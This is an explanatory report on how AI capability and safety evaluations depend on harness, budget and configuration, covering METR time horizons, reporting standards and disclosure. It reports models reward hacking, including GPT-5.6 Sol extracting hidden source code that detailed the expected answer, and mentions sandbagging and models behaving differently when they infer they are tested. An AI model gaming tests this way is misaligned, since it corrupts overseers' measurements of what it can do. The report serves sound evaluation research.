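Comparisons between old and new models are especially likely to be unfair, because evaluators keep improving their tests. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and moved from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect. It then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out the others because they were no longer available, would have needed major changes to the harness, or had never been close to the leading models of their time.

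GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes on the old test to 214 on the new one, while that of one GPT-4 version fell from 8.5 to 3.6. GPT-5's horizon was therefore 16 times as long as GPT-4's on the old test and 59 times as long on the new one. Comparing GPT-5's new result with GPT-4's old one would give a ratio of 25, which matches neither test.

METR attributes most of these changes to the new tasks and random variation. To isolate the effect of the software, it ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. Two models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in Vivaria, so even a change of infrastructure can favour some models over others. An evaluator who changes the harness should therefore rerun several old models, both weak and strong, rather than adjust every old score by the same amount.

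Trends can be more robust than individual results. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could make the models' time horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. But the doubling time of the leading models' time horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same number doesn't affect their growth rate.

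METR's new test raised the estimates for recent models and lowered those for older ones, so the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. By May 2026, METR considered measurements above 16 hours on the new test unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

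### What each kind of comparison can support

Testing models in a shared harness shows how they compare in that harness and at that budget, for example that "X beats Y by 6 points in harness 1". This is the right comparison for a company that has already built its product around harness 1 and wants to choose a model for it. It is weaker evidence about the models in general, particularly if the developer of one of them made the harness. OpenAI suggests the open-source version of Codex as a fixed harness for comparing coding agents. But OpenAI optimised Codex for its own models, so a win for an OpenAI model in Codex should be less convincing than a win in a rival's harness.

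Comparing models in a small set of harnesses can support a broader claim. OpenAI also accepts this for controlled comparisons if evaluators choose the set in advance. If X clearly beat Y in four quite different harnesses, its lead would probably carry over to a fifth. In the invented example, each model wins in one harness, so evaluators should report that the order depends on the harness. Averaging the results would give Y a 2.5-point lead that appears in neither harness. Starace recommends adding at least one alternative harness to any evaluation, which is often enough to reveal this kind of reversal.

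Testing each model in its best configuration supports a claim about what capable users could get from it. This comparison suits the question of which of two models would be more dangerous in an attacker's hands, because the attacker can choose a different harness for each. But the evaluators have to search equally hard for each model's best configuration, then score those configurations on new tasks. Otherwise, on 100 tasks, picking the top score could by luck alone put a model tested in 20 harnesses about 6 points ahead of an equally good model tested in two.

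## When does a score show that a model can, or cannot, do something?

People also use scores to make claims about a single model, for example that it can break into a corporate network or that it cannot design a pathogen. A model can do something if it succeeds reliably in at least one allowed configuration, and cannot do it if there is no such configuration. Neither claim is complete until the evaluator states how much help and budget the model may have, and how often it must succeed.

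### What "can" and "cannot" leave out

The logic is the same as for a danger threshold. R is now the set of configurations that the evaluator allows, which fixes the help and the budget, and r, the success rate that counts as reliable, replaces the threshold t. For any R and r, exactly one of the two claims is true. But suppose a model breaks into a practice network in 8% of attempts with a standard harness, and in 40% with a custom harness and ten times the budget. Two evaluators who agree on every fact about the model can still report opposite conclusions. One who allows only the standard harness and requires a 50% success rate will report that the model can't break in, while one who allows the custom harness and the larger budget and requires a 10% success rate will report that it can.

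*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a capability as the set of targets that a system can reach within stated limits on work and input. This definition includes the first two conditions, and adding a required success rate would complete it.

A "can" claim stays true if the evaluator allows more configurations or accepts a lower success rate, while a "cannot" claim stays true under the opposite changes, fewer configurations or a higher required rate. If a model can't break into the network with any budget up to 100 million tokens, it can't with 10 million either, but it might with a billion.

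### Failure without inability

Psychologists had to deal with misleading failures long before AI evaluators did. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies psychologists' distinction between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does when tested) to machines. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet when researchers show them puppet shows, they stare longer at objects that float without support. They have some understanding of gravity, which their poor hand control may hide.

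A fair test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up around people don't learn to speak, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. His failure to master it was much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than their failure to speak.

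Firestone's example for machines is a study in which nine image-recognition networks did little or no better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one version of the problem, people need about six examples, while the best network had learned almost nothing after a million. Limited vision, unfair answer options and a task designed around people didn't explain the failure. Firestone accepts that some other test might reveal the ability. The evidence supports "cannot" because few other explanations remain, but the conclusion applies only to networks of that kind.

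### Success without ability

Success can also be misleading. If the answer to every question in a quiz is B, a model instructed to always answer B will get full marks. By the definition above, it can answer the questions, even if it would fail without that instruction.

Philosophers often take "she can do it" to mean "she would do it if she tried." Some have adapted this to machine learning by saying that a model can do a task if, in some configuration, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at the task. Calling an output an attempt means only that this explanation predicts the model's outputs better than the alternatives, not that the model has intentions.

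An evaluator can check whether a model is attempting a question by editing the question. The model's answer should change if the edit matters to the task and stay the same otherwise. If the right answer becomes C and the model still answers B, it wasn't attempting the question. The evaluator discards the runs that weren't attempts and calculates the success rate from the rest. If only a few runs remain, the result is weak evidence. The check is harder for long agent tasks, because two runs may differ even if the evaluator changes nothing.

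Three difficult cases show what each idea contributes.

On Firestone's distinction, a refusal limits performance, so evaluators should stop the model from refusing and test it again. On the conditional account, a refusal isn't an attempt, so the earlier model that refused 30 of its 100 tasks would score 57% on the other 70. Discarding non-attempts doesn't help with password-locked models, which can give wrong answers that look like honest attempts.

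One problem with the conditional account is that it could count a model as able to do a dangerous task even if nobody can ever get the model to attempt it, and so nobody could use the ability. A perfect filter on a developer's servers is a different case, because the model keeps its ability and someone who stole it could run it without the filter. The claim that a system cannot do the task could therefore be true of the product but false of the model.

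A model that can't open a network connection will fail every test of network attacks, even if it has the skill to carry them out. Evaluators should supply the missing tool and, if the model then succeeds, report that it can carry out the attack "with a command line and network access". But if the tool is a private database of unpublished flaws that no attacker could get, the configuration doesn't belong in R, and a success with it doesn't show what an attacker could do.

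Suppose a model guesses six-digit codes at random. It will eventually get one right, but it can't work out the code, whether that means getting it right reliably or changing its guess when the code changes. Still, a user who can make a million guesses at a tenth of a cent each has a 63% chance of getting in for $1,000. For a threat assessment, what the user can do with the model matters more than whether the model can work out the code. In this case the model still adds no danger, because a few lines of ordinary software could guess just as well.

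### Did the model do the work, or did the harness?

A sceptic may attribute a high score to a strong harness rather than to the model. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench in one harness and 78% in Claude Code, and the sceptic might say the gain came from Claude Code.

A threat assessment often doesn't need to separate the model's contribution from the harness's, because an attacker who can get both can do whatever they achieve together. The distinction matters more for predicting how the model will do on new tasks or in another harness, or for deciding whether restricting the model would reduce the danger. If the harness accounts for nearly all of the performance, an attacker could swap in a different model.

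One way to check whether a high score comes from the harness is to run a weaker model in it. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 47%, so the harness can't account for all of Opus's score. If Sonnet had scored 75%, the harness would have been a much more plausible explanation. However, a low score from the weaker model doesn't prove that the harness contains no answers, because a hint may help only a model that is good enough to use it.

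Evaluators can also remove the harness's components one at a time, but this can understate a component's importance when another makes up for its loss. Suppose an agent scores 58% with its full harness, 57% without memory, 56% without automatic retries, and 35% without both. Removing either component lowers the score by at most 2 points, but removing both lowers it by 23. Evaluators should therefore remove some components in pairs. They should also read the failed runs, since an agent may fail only because its prompt still includes instructions to use a tool that was removed.

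Someone has to check the prompts and tools for answers to the test tasks. An instruction to "check your work before submitting" is general advice, but one to "look for a weak password on the backup server" does part of the task if that server has one. *From Grind to Grasp* would class the second instruction as assistance, a change in the input that reduces the work needed to reach a target. Scoring the same harness on new tasks, written by people who haven't seen its prompts, would catch hints that the reviewer missed.

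*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) describes a more precise test, for models that handle both images and text. It measures how well a model does one step of a task when the evaluator leaves the earlier steps to the model, supplies their correct results, or supplies false ones. The same method could work for a cyberattack in which the model has to find a flaw and then exploit it. The results might look like this:

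| What the model knows about the flaw | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so it must find the flaw itself | 10% |
| The correct flaw | 70% |
| A false flaw | 4% |

This model can exploit most flaws that someone points out, but it rarely finds flaws on its own. A harness that lists the flaws in the test networks could raise its score towards 70% without making it any more dangerous to a network whose flaws nobody knows. False leads make the model do worse than no leads, lowering its score to 4%.

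### How GPT-5.4's time horizon fell by half

A best-found score can overstate a model's ability because of luck, contamination, hints in the harness or reward hacking, where the model finds a way to get credit without doing the task. Reward hacking had a large effect on METR's measurement of GPT-5.4's time horizon.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon as a way to compare AI systems with people. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It doesn't measure how long the model works, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

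The curve can take the form

p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^b]

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 12 hours and b is 1. The model then succeeds 80% of the time on 3-hour tasks and 99% of the time on tasks of only about 7 minutes. Whether it "can do 3-hour tasks" therefore depends on the success rate required. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

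Even the 50% figure averages over tasks with very different success rates. METR initially estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks are also mostly self-contained software problems with automatic scoring. Agents do worse when the work is messier or when people judge the whole result, so a long horizon doesn't show that a model could do an employee's job.

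The first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon on software tasks was roughly 13 hours. According to OpenAI, human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, and excluding these lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Without that review, readers would have believed that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks about twice as long as the evidence supported. METR looks for reward hacking with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the flagged runs before it changes any scores.

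METR (2026) detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
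| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these measurements robust. Its standard method is to count cheating as failure, but this may understate Sol's ability, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success credits Sol with work it didn't do. The conditional account supports discarding the runs with cheating, since they weren't attempts at the intended task, but discarding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

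A better remedy is to fix the faults and run the tasks again. METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks also affects how often models cheat, so a different configuration might reduce cheating. Evaluators should still keep the cheating runs, because extracting hidden code, though a failure in a test of software engineering, could be relevant evidence in an assessment of hacking ability.

*From Grind to Grasp* calls a test sound if every output that passes meets the intended goal, and complete if every output that meets the goal passes. Evaluators need a sound test to claim that a model can do something, since otherwise the successes may be false. They need a complete test to claim that it can't, since a capable model may fail every time if a task has missing files or its scoring rejects correct answers over some unstated detail.

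### What does a success cost?

When someone can try repeatedly, the average cost of a success is often more informative than whether the model can succeed at all. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and costs a, a success takes 1/p attempts on average and so costs a/p. With a 2% success rate and attempts at $50 each, that is $2,500. But an attacker who spends $2,500 on 50 attempts has only a 64% chance of at least one success. A 95% chance takes 149 attempts, which cost $7,450.

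This assumes that the attacker can recognise a success for free. If checking each result costs v, the expected cost per success becomes (a + v)/p. If an expert charges $200 to check each result, a success costs $12,500. If each check takes a $10,000 laboratory experiment, a success costs $502,500. A 2% success rate is therefore much more worrying for a software exploit that the attacker can test on their own computer than for a biological protocol.

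A failed attempt can also end the attack. Let q be the chance that a failure alerts the defenders and they shut the attacker out. The chance of succeeding before that happens is

p / [p + (1 − p)q]

With p = 2% and q = 10%, this is about 17%, however much money the attacker has. The $2,500 figure would badly overstate this threat.

It also matters whether the attacker needs a particular target. A 2% average could mean that the model has a 2% chance against every network, or that it always breaks into 2% of networks and never into the rest. In the second case, someone who wants to attack one hospital will probably gain nothing from more attempts. A criminal who would accept any victim can move on to the next network, and will pay about $2,500 per success in either case.

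Whether $2,500 is cheap depends on what the attack is worth and what else the attacker could do. An attack at that price would matter a great deal if the only alternative were to hire a specialist for $50,000, but not if a working tool were on sale for $500. With a stated budget, "cannot" can also mean that a success would cost more than the adversary can spend.

### What each result lets an evaluator claim

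The table shows what each of the four kinds of result lets an evaluator claim about the invented model from the first section. The best-found claim holds only if the 58% comes from tasks that the evaluators didn't use to choose the configuration, and if they checked the successful runs for cheating. The worst-case row adds the earlier allowances to 58%: about 8 points for sampling error, 10 for better elicitation and 5 for six months of progress.

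| Result | A claim it permits | A claim it doesn't permit |
|---|---|---|
| Default | "In the consumer app at default settings, the model completed 12% of the tasks." | "The model can complete only 12% of the tasks." |
| Best-found | "A customer with this harness and budget can get the model to complete about 58% of the tasks, and may be able to do better." | "The model cannot complete more than 58% of the tasks." |
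| Worst-case | "We estimate that customers with this budget will stay below about 81% for the next six months, if our allowances are large enough." | "Nobody can get the model above 81%." |
| Deployment distribution | "Weighted by current use, the model's mean score was 16.9%, and 1% of use was in a configuration that scored above 50%." | "An attacker would succeed 16.9% of the time." |

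## What should a report say about the configuration it tested?

A report should describe the configuration that produced each result, because readers otherwise can't check whether the result supports a claim. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking of any safety evaluation what the evaluators measured and which claims that supports. For example, a model that finds errors planted in published laboratory protocols may still be unable to help someone whose own experiment has failed. Readers can't answer either question from a report that says only "the model scored 58%".

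### OpenAI's three kinds of claim

In May 2026, OpenAI proposed that the claim should determine the configuration. It described three kinds of claim, each with its own set-up and evidence.

Evaluators who claim that a system can complete some type of task should use the strongest credible set-up, with the harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use. The report should describe that set-up, the guidance evaluators had on elicitation, and the tokens, time and money they spent. It should also explain why performance in that set-up is a fair proxy for the ability in question. In the A-to-F example, the right set-up for this claim is configuration E, which scored 58%.

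To support a claim that one system outperforms another under shared conditions, evaluators should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use either one harness or a set of harnesses chosen in advance. The report should describe all of these, along with each system's cost or token use and the comparison's known limitations. OpenAI thinks evaluators would ideally build a custom harness for every task and system to get each system's best performance, but considers this impractical for now.

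To support a claim that safeguards are good enough, evaluators should use the strongest credible attack that the stated adversary could manage. The report should specify which safeguards were on and the attack's method, harness and budget. If the evaluators tried only single prompts, they can claim only that the safeguards resist simple prompting.

Whatever the claim, OpenAI wants reports to explain how evaluators looked for refusals, contamination, reward hacking and sandbagging, and how any confirmed cases changed the score. The change can be large. GPT-5.4's time horizon fell by half after such a review.

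The scheme works less well for rule-out claims. "What a capable user would reasonably use" may be much less than a determined attacker would use, and the scheme doesn't require evaluators to allow for what they missed.

OpenAI also develops models that undergo these evaluations. Much of its advice is against its own interests, because stronger elicitation raises scores on dangerous tasks and can oblige a developer to add protections. But words such as "credible" and "reasonably" leave a lot to judgement. OpenAI also makes its list of details to report "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", and doesn't specify who should see the details that a report leaves out.

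### Tests of behaviour

The scheme leaves out claims about misalignment and other behavioural tendencies, partly because a harness that lets a model work for longer may also change which kinds of unintended behaviour appear. Evaluators therefore can't simply pick the harness with the highest score.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) recommends how to design, run and report safety evaluations, which it defines as tests of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm rather than of specific capabilities. That includes harm the user doesn't intend, as when someone asks for the right dose of a drug. A developer couldn't use such tests alone to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

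Reports on behaviour tests also need to disclose what the model could infer about the test's purpose, which capability reports can often skip. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose shifted its score substantially in one direction, and a wrong purpose shifted it in the other.

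A behaviour report should reproduce the instructions the model received, because a few words about the purpose of the test can change the result. A model that guesses the test's purpose wrongly may look less safe than it is, although the usual worry is that models behave better when they suspect a test.

One configuration may not be enough to support a claim about behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three sources of evidence: fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing.

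### STREAM and VERSIO-AI

Two other proposals cover capability tests in more detail. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a reporting standard for benchmarks of dangerous chemical and biological ability. They work at organisations including METR, SecureBio and Stanford, and consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. STREAM requires a report to give the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the elicitation techniques. The report must also give the number of test runs, the uncertainty in the score and the results under alternative conditions.

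STREAM goes further than OpenAI's scheme on rule-out claims. Developers have to state which results would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and whether they registered those conditions before testing. They also have to report how long they allowed for interpreting the results before deployment, and any notable disagreements about what the results meant. But STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could follow it perfectly while describing a weak test.

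*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) proposes VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for academic papers that test language models on practical tasks. Gringras and Salahshoor developed it after finding a gap in existing guidelines. Even TRIPOD-LLM, a medical guideline for language models with 19 main items, doesn't cover settings such as reasoning mode, tools and harness. They want journals to require at least three items: the exact model version, the level of capability that a paper's claims cover, and whether reasoning was on. Reporting these would take about two sentences. The other ten items apply where relevant. The current version is a draft for public comment.

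The table compares the details that OpenAI lists, the questions in STREAM's summary checklist, and the three-item minimum from VERSIO-AI.

| Detail | OpenAI | STREAM | VERSIO-AI minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning setting | Yes | Not separately | Yes |
| Harness and tools | Yes | Not separately | No |
| Budget | Yes | Not separately | No |
| Safeguards | Yes | Yes | No |
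| Statistical uncertainty | No | Yes | No |
| Results in other configurations | No | Yes | No |

All three connect the configuration to a claim and require more than the model's name. OpenAI's list is the most specific about the harness and budget, while STREAM has one broad question about elicitation techniques. STREAM is stronger on statistics and alternative conditions. An evaluator who followed both would cover every row. The VERSIO-AI minimum requires too little for a dangerous-capability report, but a journal could enforce it for thousands of papers.

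Official standards are less settled. In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues wrote that there was no widely used standard for documenting dangerous-capability evaluations. In 2026, OpenAI still described national and international standards as emerging, and offered its list as a contribution to them. The EU code and the California law deal more with developers' safety frameworks than with the details of a single test.

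### What published studies leave out

The minimum is low because most papers don't meet even that. Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a database of research papers, for work on language models from January 2022 to April 2026. Of 112,303 candidates, 18,574 had tested at least one named model on a practical task and reported a number. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4-Flash, to record the settings from every title and abstract, and two people independently coded a sample to check its work. They could also extract settings from the full text of 4,766 papers, about a quarter of the 18,574.

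| What the papers disclosed | Share |
|---|---|
| Reasoning on or off, in abstracts on reasoning models | 2.2% (23 of 1,044) |
| Reasoning on or off, in full texts on reasoning models | 21.2% (111 of 524) |
| Tool use, in full texts on models that can use tools | 5.6% |
| Date of the evaluation, in full texts | 18.4% (877 of 4,757) |
| Every setting that applied, in full texts | 1.2% (36 of 3,052) |

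An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general rather than the models tested. The odds of such a conclusion rose by about 23% with each year of publication. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a clinical study of GPT-4o mini with no reasoning, tools or web search. Its abstract concludes that language models fail at diagnosis, and a newspaper reports that AI fails at it. The study may be sound, but its abstract omits the details that limit the conclusion.

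Several undisclosed settings can together have a much larger effect than any one of them. If nine settings each reduce a model's performance by 5% and the losses multiply, the model keeps 0.95⁹, or 63%, of its original performance. If each reduces it by 10%, the model keeps only 39%. Gringras and Salahshoor sketch a real case in which nine downgrades lower a score on SWE-bench Verified from 80.8% to 9.9%. They measured only three of those steps directly, and each of the three also involved a change of model, so the case is better as an illustration than as an estimate.

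The audit also measured how far the tested models were behind the best ones available at the time. On Epoch AI's combined index, the median gap was 10.45 points, larger than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year. These figures are less certain than the disclosure rates because most papers gave no test date, so the researchers assumed one 180 days before publication. When they assumed a full year instead, the median gap fell to 3.83 points. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, it was 3.52. The researchers also treated unspecified mentions of "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5, which widened the gap slightly. In every version of the analysis, the typical paper still tested models behind the frontier.

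The 52.5% estimate is itself uncertain. DeepSeek's model missed about a quarter of the abstracts that the human coders classed as general, so the researchers corrected its count upwards. The estimate would be 50.2% using one coder's labels and 58.6% using the other's, so about half of the abstracts generalise either way.

The 2.2% is a harsh measure because abstracts have little space. The 21.2% is a fairer guide to what a careful reader could find out, but it comes from papers with accessible full texts, which over-represent medicine and education. The audit also records only whether a paper mentioned a setting, not whether the choice was good, and it can't show that any paper's conclusion would change with a better model or configuration. Gringras and Salahshoor recommend their own checklist as the remedy, though they preregistered their analysis plan and list their departures from it.

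For safety evaluations, the audit's main limitation is that it covers academic papers and excludes those that tested only in-house or unreleased models. Developers' own reports may be better or worse. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a discouraging fall in the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from 58 to 40 over two editions. The index measures how much developers disclose.

### Would the details help attackers?

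Some details would clearly help people misuse a model. For example, the harness that AISI's experts built to apply a jailbreak throughout long tasks would be useful to anyone who wanted to do the same, so nobody should publish it while it still works.

Most of a configuration is not dangerous to reveal. An attacker learns very little from knowing that evaluators allowed 50 million tokens per task, made one attempt and turned the filters off. A report can include these details and describe the harness in general terms, for example as one with long-term memory and automatic retries, while withholding the prompts and code.

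The withheld parts can go into a confidential annex. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give hazardous details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement in the report. The statement would be most useful if it confirmed that the evaluators used the configuration described and that nothing in the annex undermines the conclusion, because a general assurance of review would add little.

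Outside evaluators are starting to get the access this needs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it was doing this because it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Preventing misuse is a much better reason to withhold information than commercial sensitivity, because a company can call almost any harness commercially sensitive. A report should therefore specify which reason applies to each thing it withholds.

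The public then has to trust the reviewer. Anthropic wants evaluators to have no equity in the company they evaluate. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims and report publicly on them. It also warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings.

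### Are full grids too expensive?

Testing all 1,200 combinations of settings from the earlier example on 100 tasks would take 120,000 runs. At $10 a run, that would cost $1.2 million, most of it spent on combinations nobody needs to know about.

Evaluators don't need the full grid if each configuration in the report supports a particular claim. They can add a few runs that change one setting at a time. In the A-to-F example, such runs could help show whether the harness or the budget caused most of the 13-point rise from D to E. Running D's standard harness with E's larger budget would cost about $1,000. A score of 56% would suggest that most of the rise came from the budget. A customer could then get near E's score by spending more, without the skill to build a harness, which would make the result considerably more worrying.

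Evaluators can report the configurations they tried and dropped with little extra work, because they have already run them. A short log could give each configuration, its score on the development tasks and the reason for dropping it. Readers can use the log to judge how thoroughly the evaluators searched and, if there was no separate test set, how much luck inflated the result. They should allow for more missed ability when the best score comes from three harnesses than when it comes from forty. Evaluators should also log discarded runs, since those runs determined which model won in Starace's study.

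### Won't readers just pick the number they like?

When a report gives six scores, an advertiser can quote the 12% and a critic can quote the 66%. Publishing only one score still allows a convenient choice, but the developer makes it and nobody else can see the alternatives.

Evaluators can limit this by naming the headline configuration before testing. For a best-found result, they don't yet know which configuration will score highest, so they can instead register a rule, such as "the highest-scoring configuration on the development tasks, among those a customer could reach for $10 a task". If they depart from the rule, they should report the change and the reason. Gringras and Salahshoor did this when they replaced the model that read their papers with one that cost about 7% as much per token.

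A report should put its headline result next to the claim it is meant to support, so readers can check that the two fit. Registering the configuration in advance doesn't guarantee that they do. A developer could register the consumer app as its test of a danger threshold, get 12%, and follow its plan perfectly, even though that result doesn't fit a claim about the threshold.

### A short model report

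The report below covers the invented model from the first section. The evaluators chose configuration E using separate development tasks, then ran the model once on each of 100 test tasks in every configuration and counted refusals as failures. The limit was 5 million tokens per task in A to D and 50 million in E and F. Before testing, they registered that the headline would be the highest score a customer could reach and that the threshold would be 50%. The ranges are 95% intervals that cover only sampling error and assume that errors in different configurations are independent.

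| Claim | Configuration | Budget per task | Result | Uncertainty | What the result does not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Headline:** what a skilled customer can achieve | E, custom harness | 50 million tokens | 58% | 48% to 67% | The most that any customer could achieve |
| What an app user gets without changing settings | A, consumer app | 5 million tokens | 12% | 7% to 20% | What the same user could get from an agent |
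| Average over current use | A to E, weighted by sessions | 5 or 50 million tokens | 16.9% | 12% to 22% | What an attacker could achieve |
| What someone with the weights could achieve | F, helpful-only variant | 50 million tokens | 66% | 56% to 75% | What further training could add |
| How much refusals hold a customer back | F minus E | 50 million tokens | 8 points | −5 to 21 points | Whether safeguards would survive a deliberate attack |
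| Estimated ceiling for customers over six months | E plus allowances | 50 million tokens | 81% (58 + 8 + 10 + 5) | Depends on allowances of about 8 points for sampling error, 10 for elicitation and 5 for progress | What a customer with a larger budget could achieve |

The log of dropped configurations and discarded runs would follow the table, with the model version, the test date and a statement from whoever reviewed the confidential annex.

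The developer should add the stronger protections. The headline result's interval extends just below 50%, so the evaluators haven't firmly established that customers can cross the threshold, but they are far from ruling it out. The developer shouldn't rely on the model's own refusals as protection, because the 8-point difference in the refusals row could easily be chance on 100 tasks. Readers who think the elicitation allowance is too small can replace it with their own. With 30 points instead of 10, the estimated ceiling would exceed 100%, and the report would place no limit on what customers could do.
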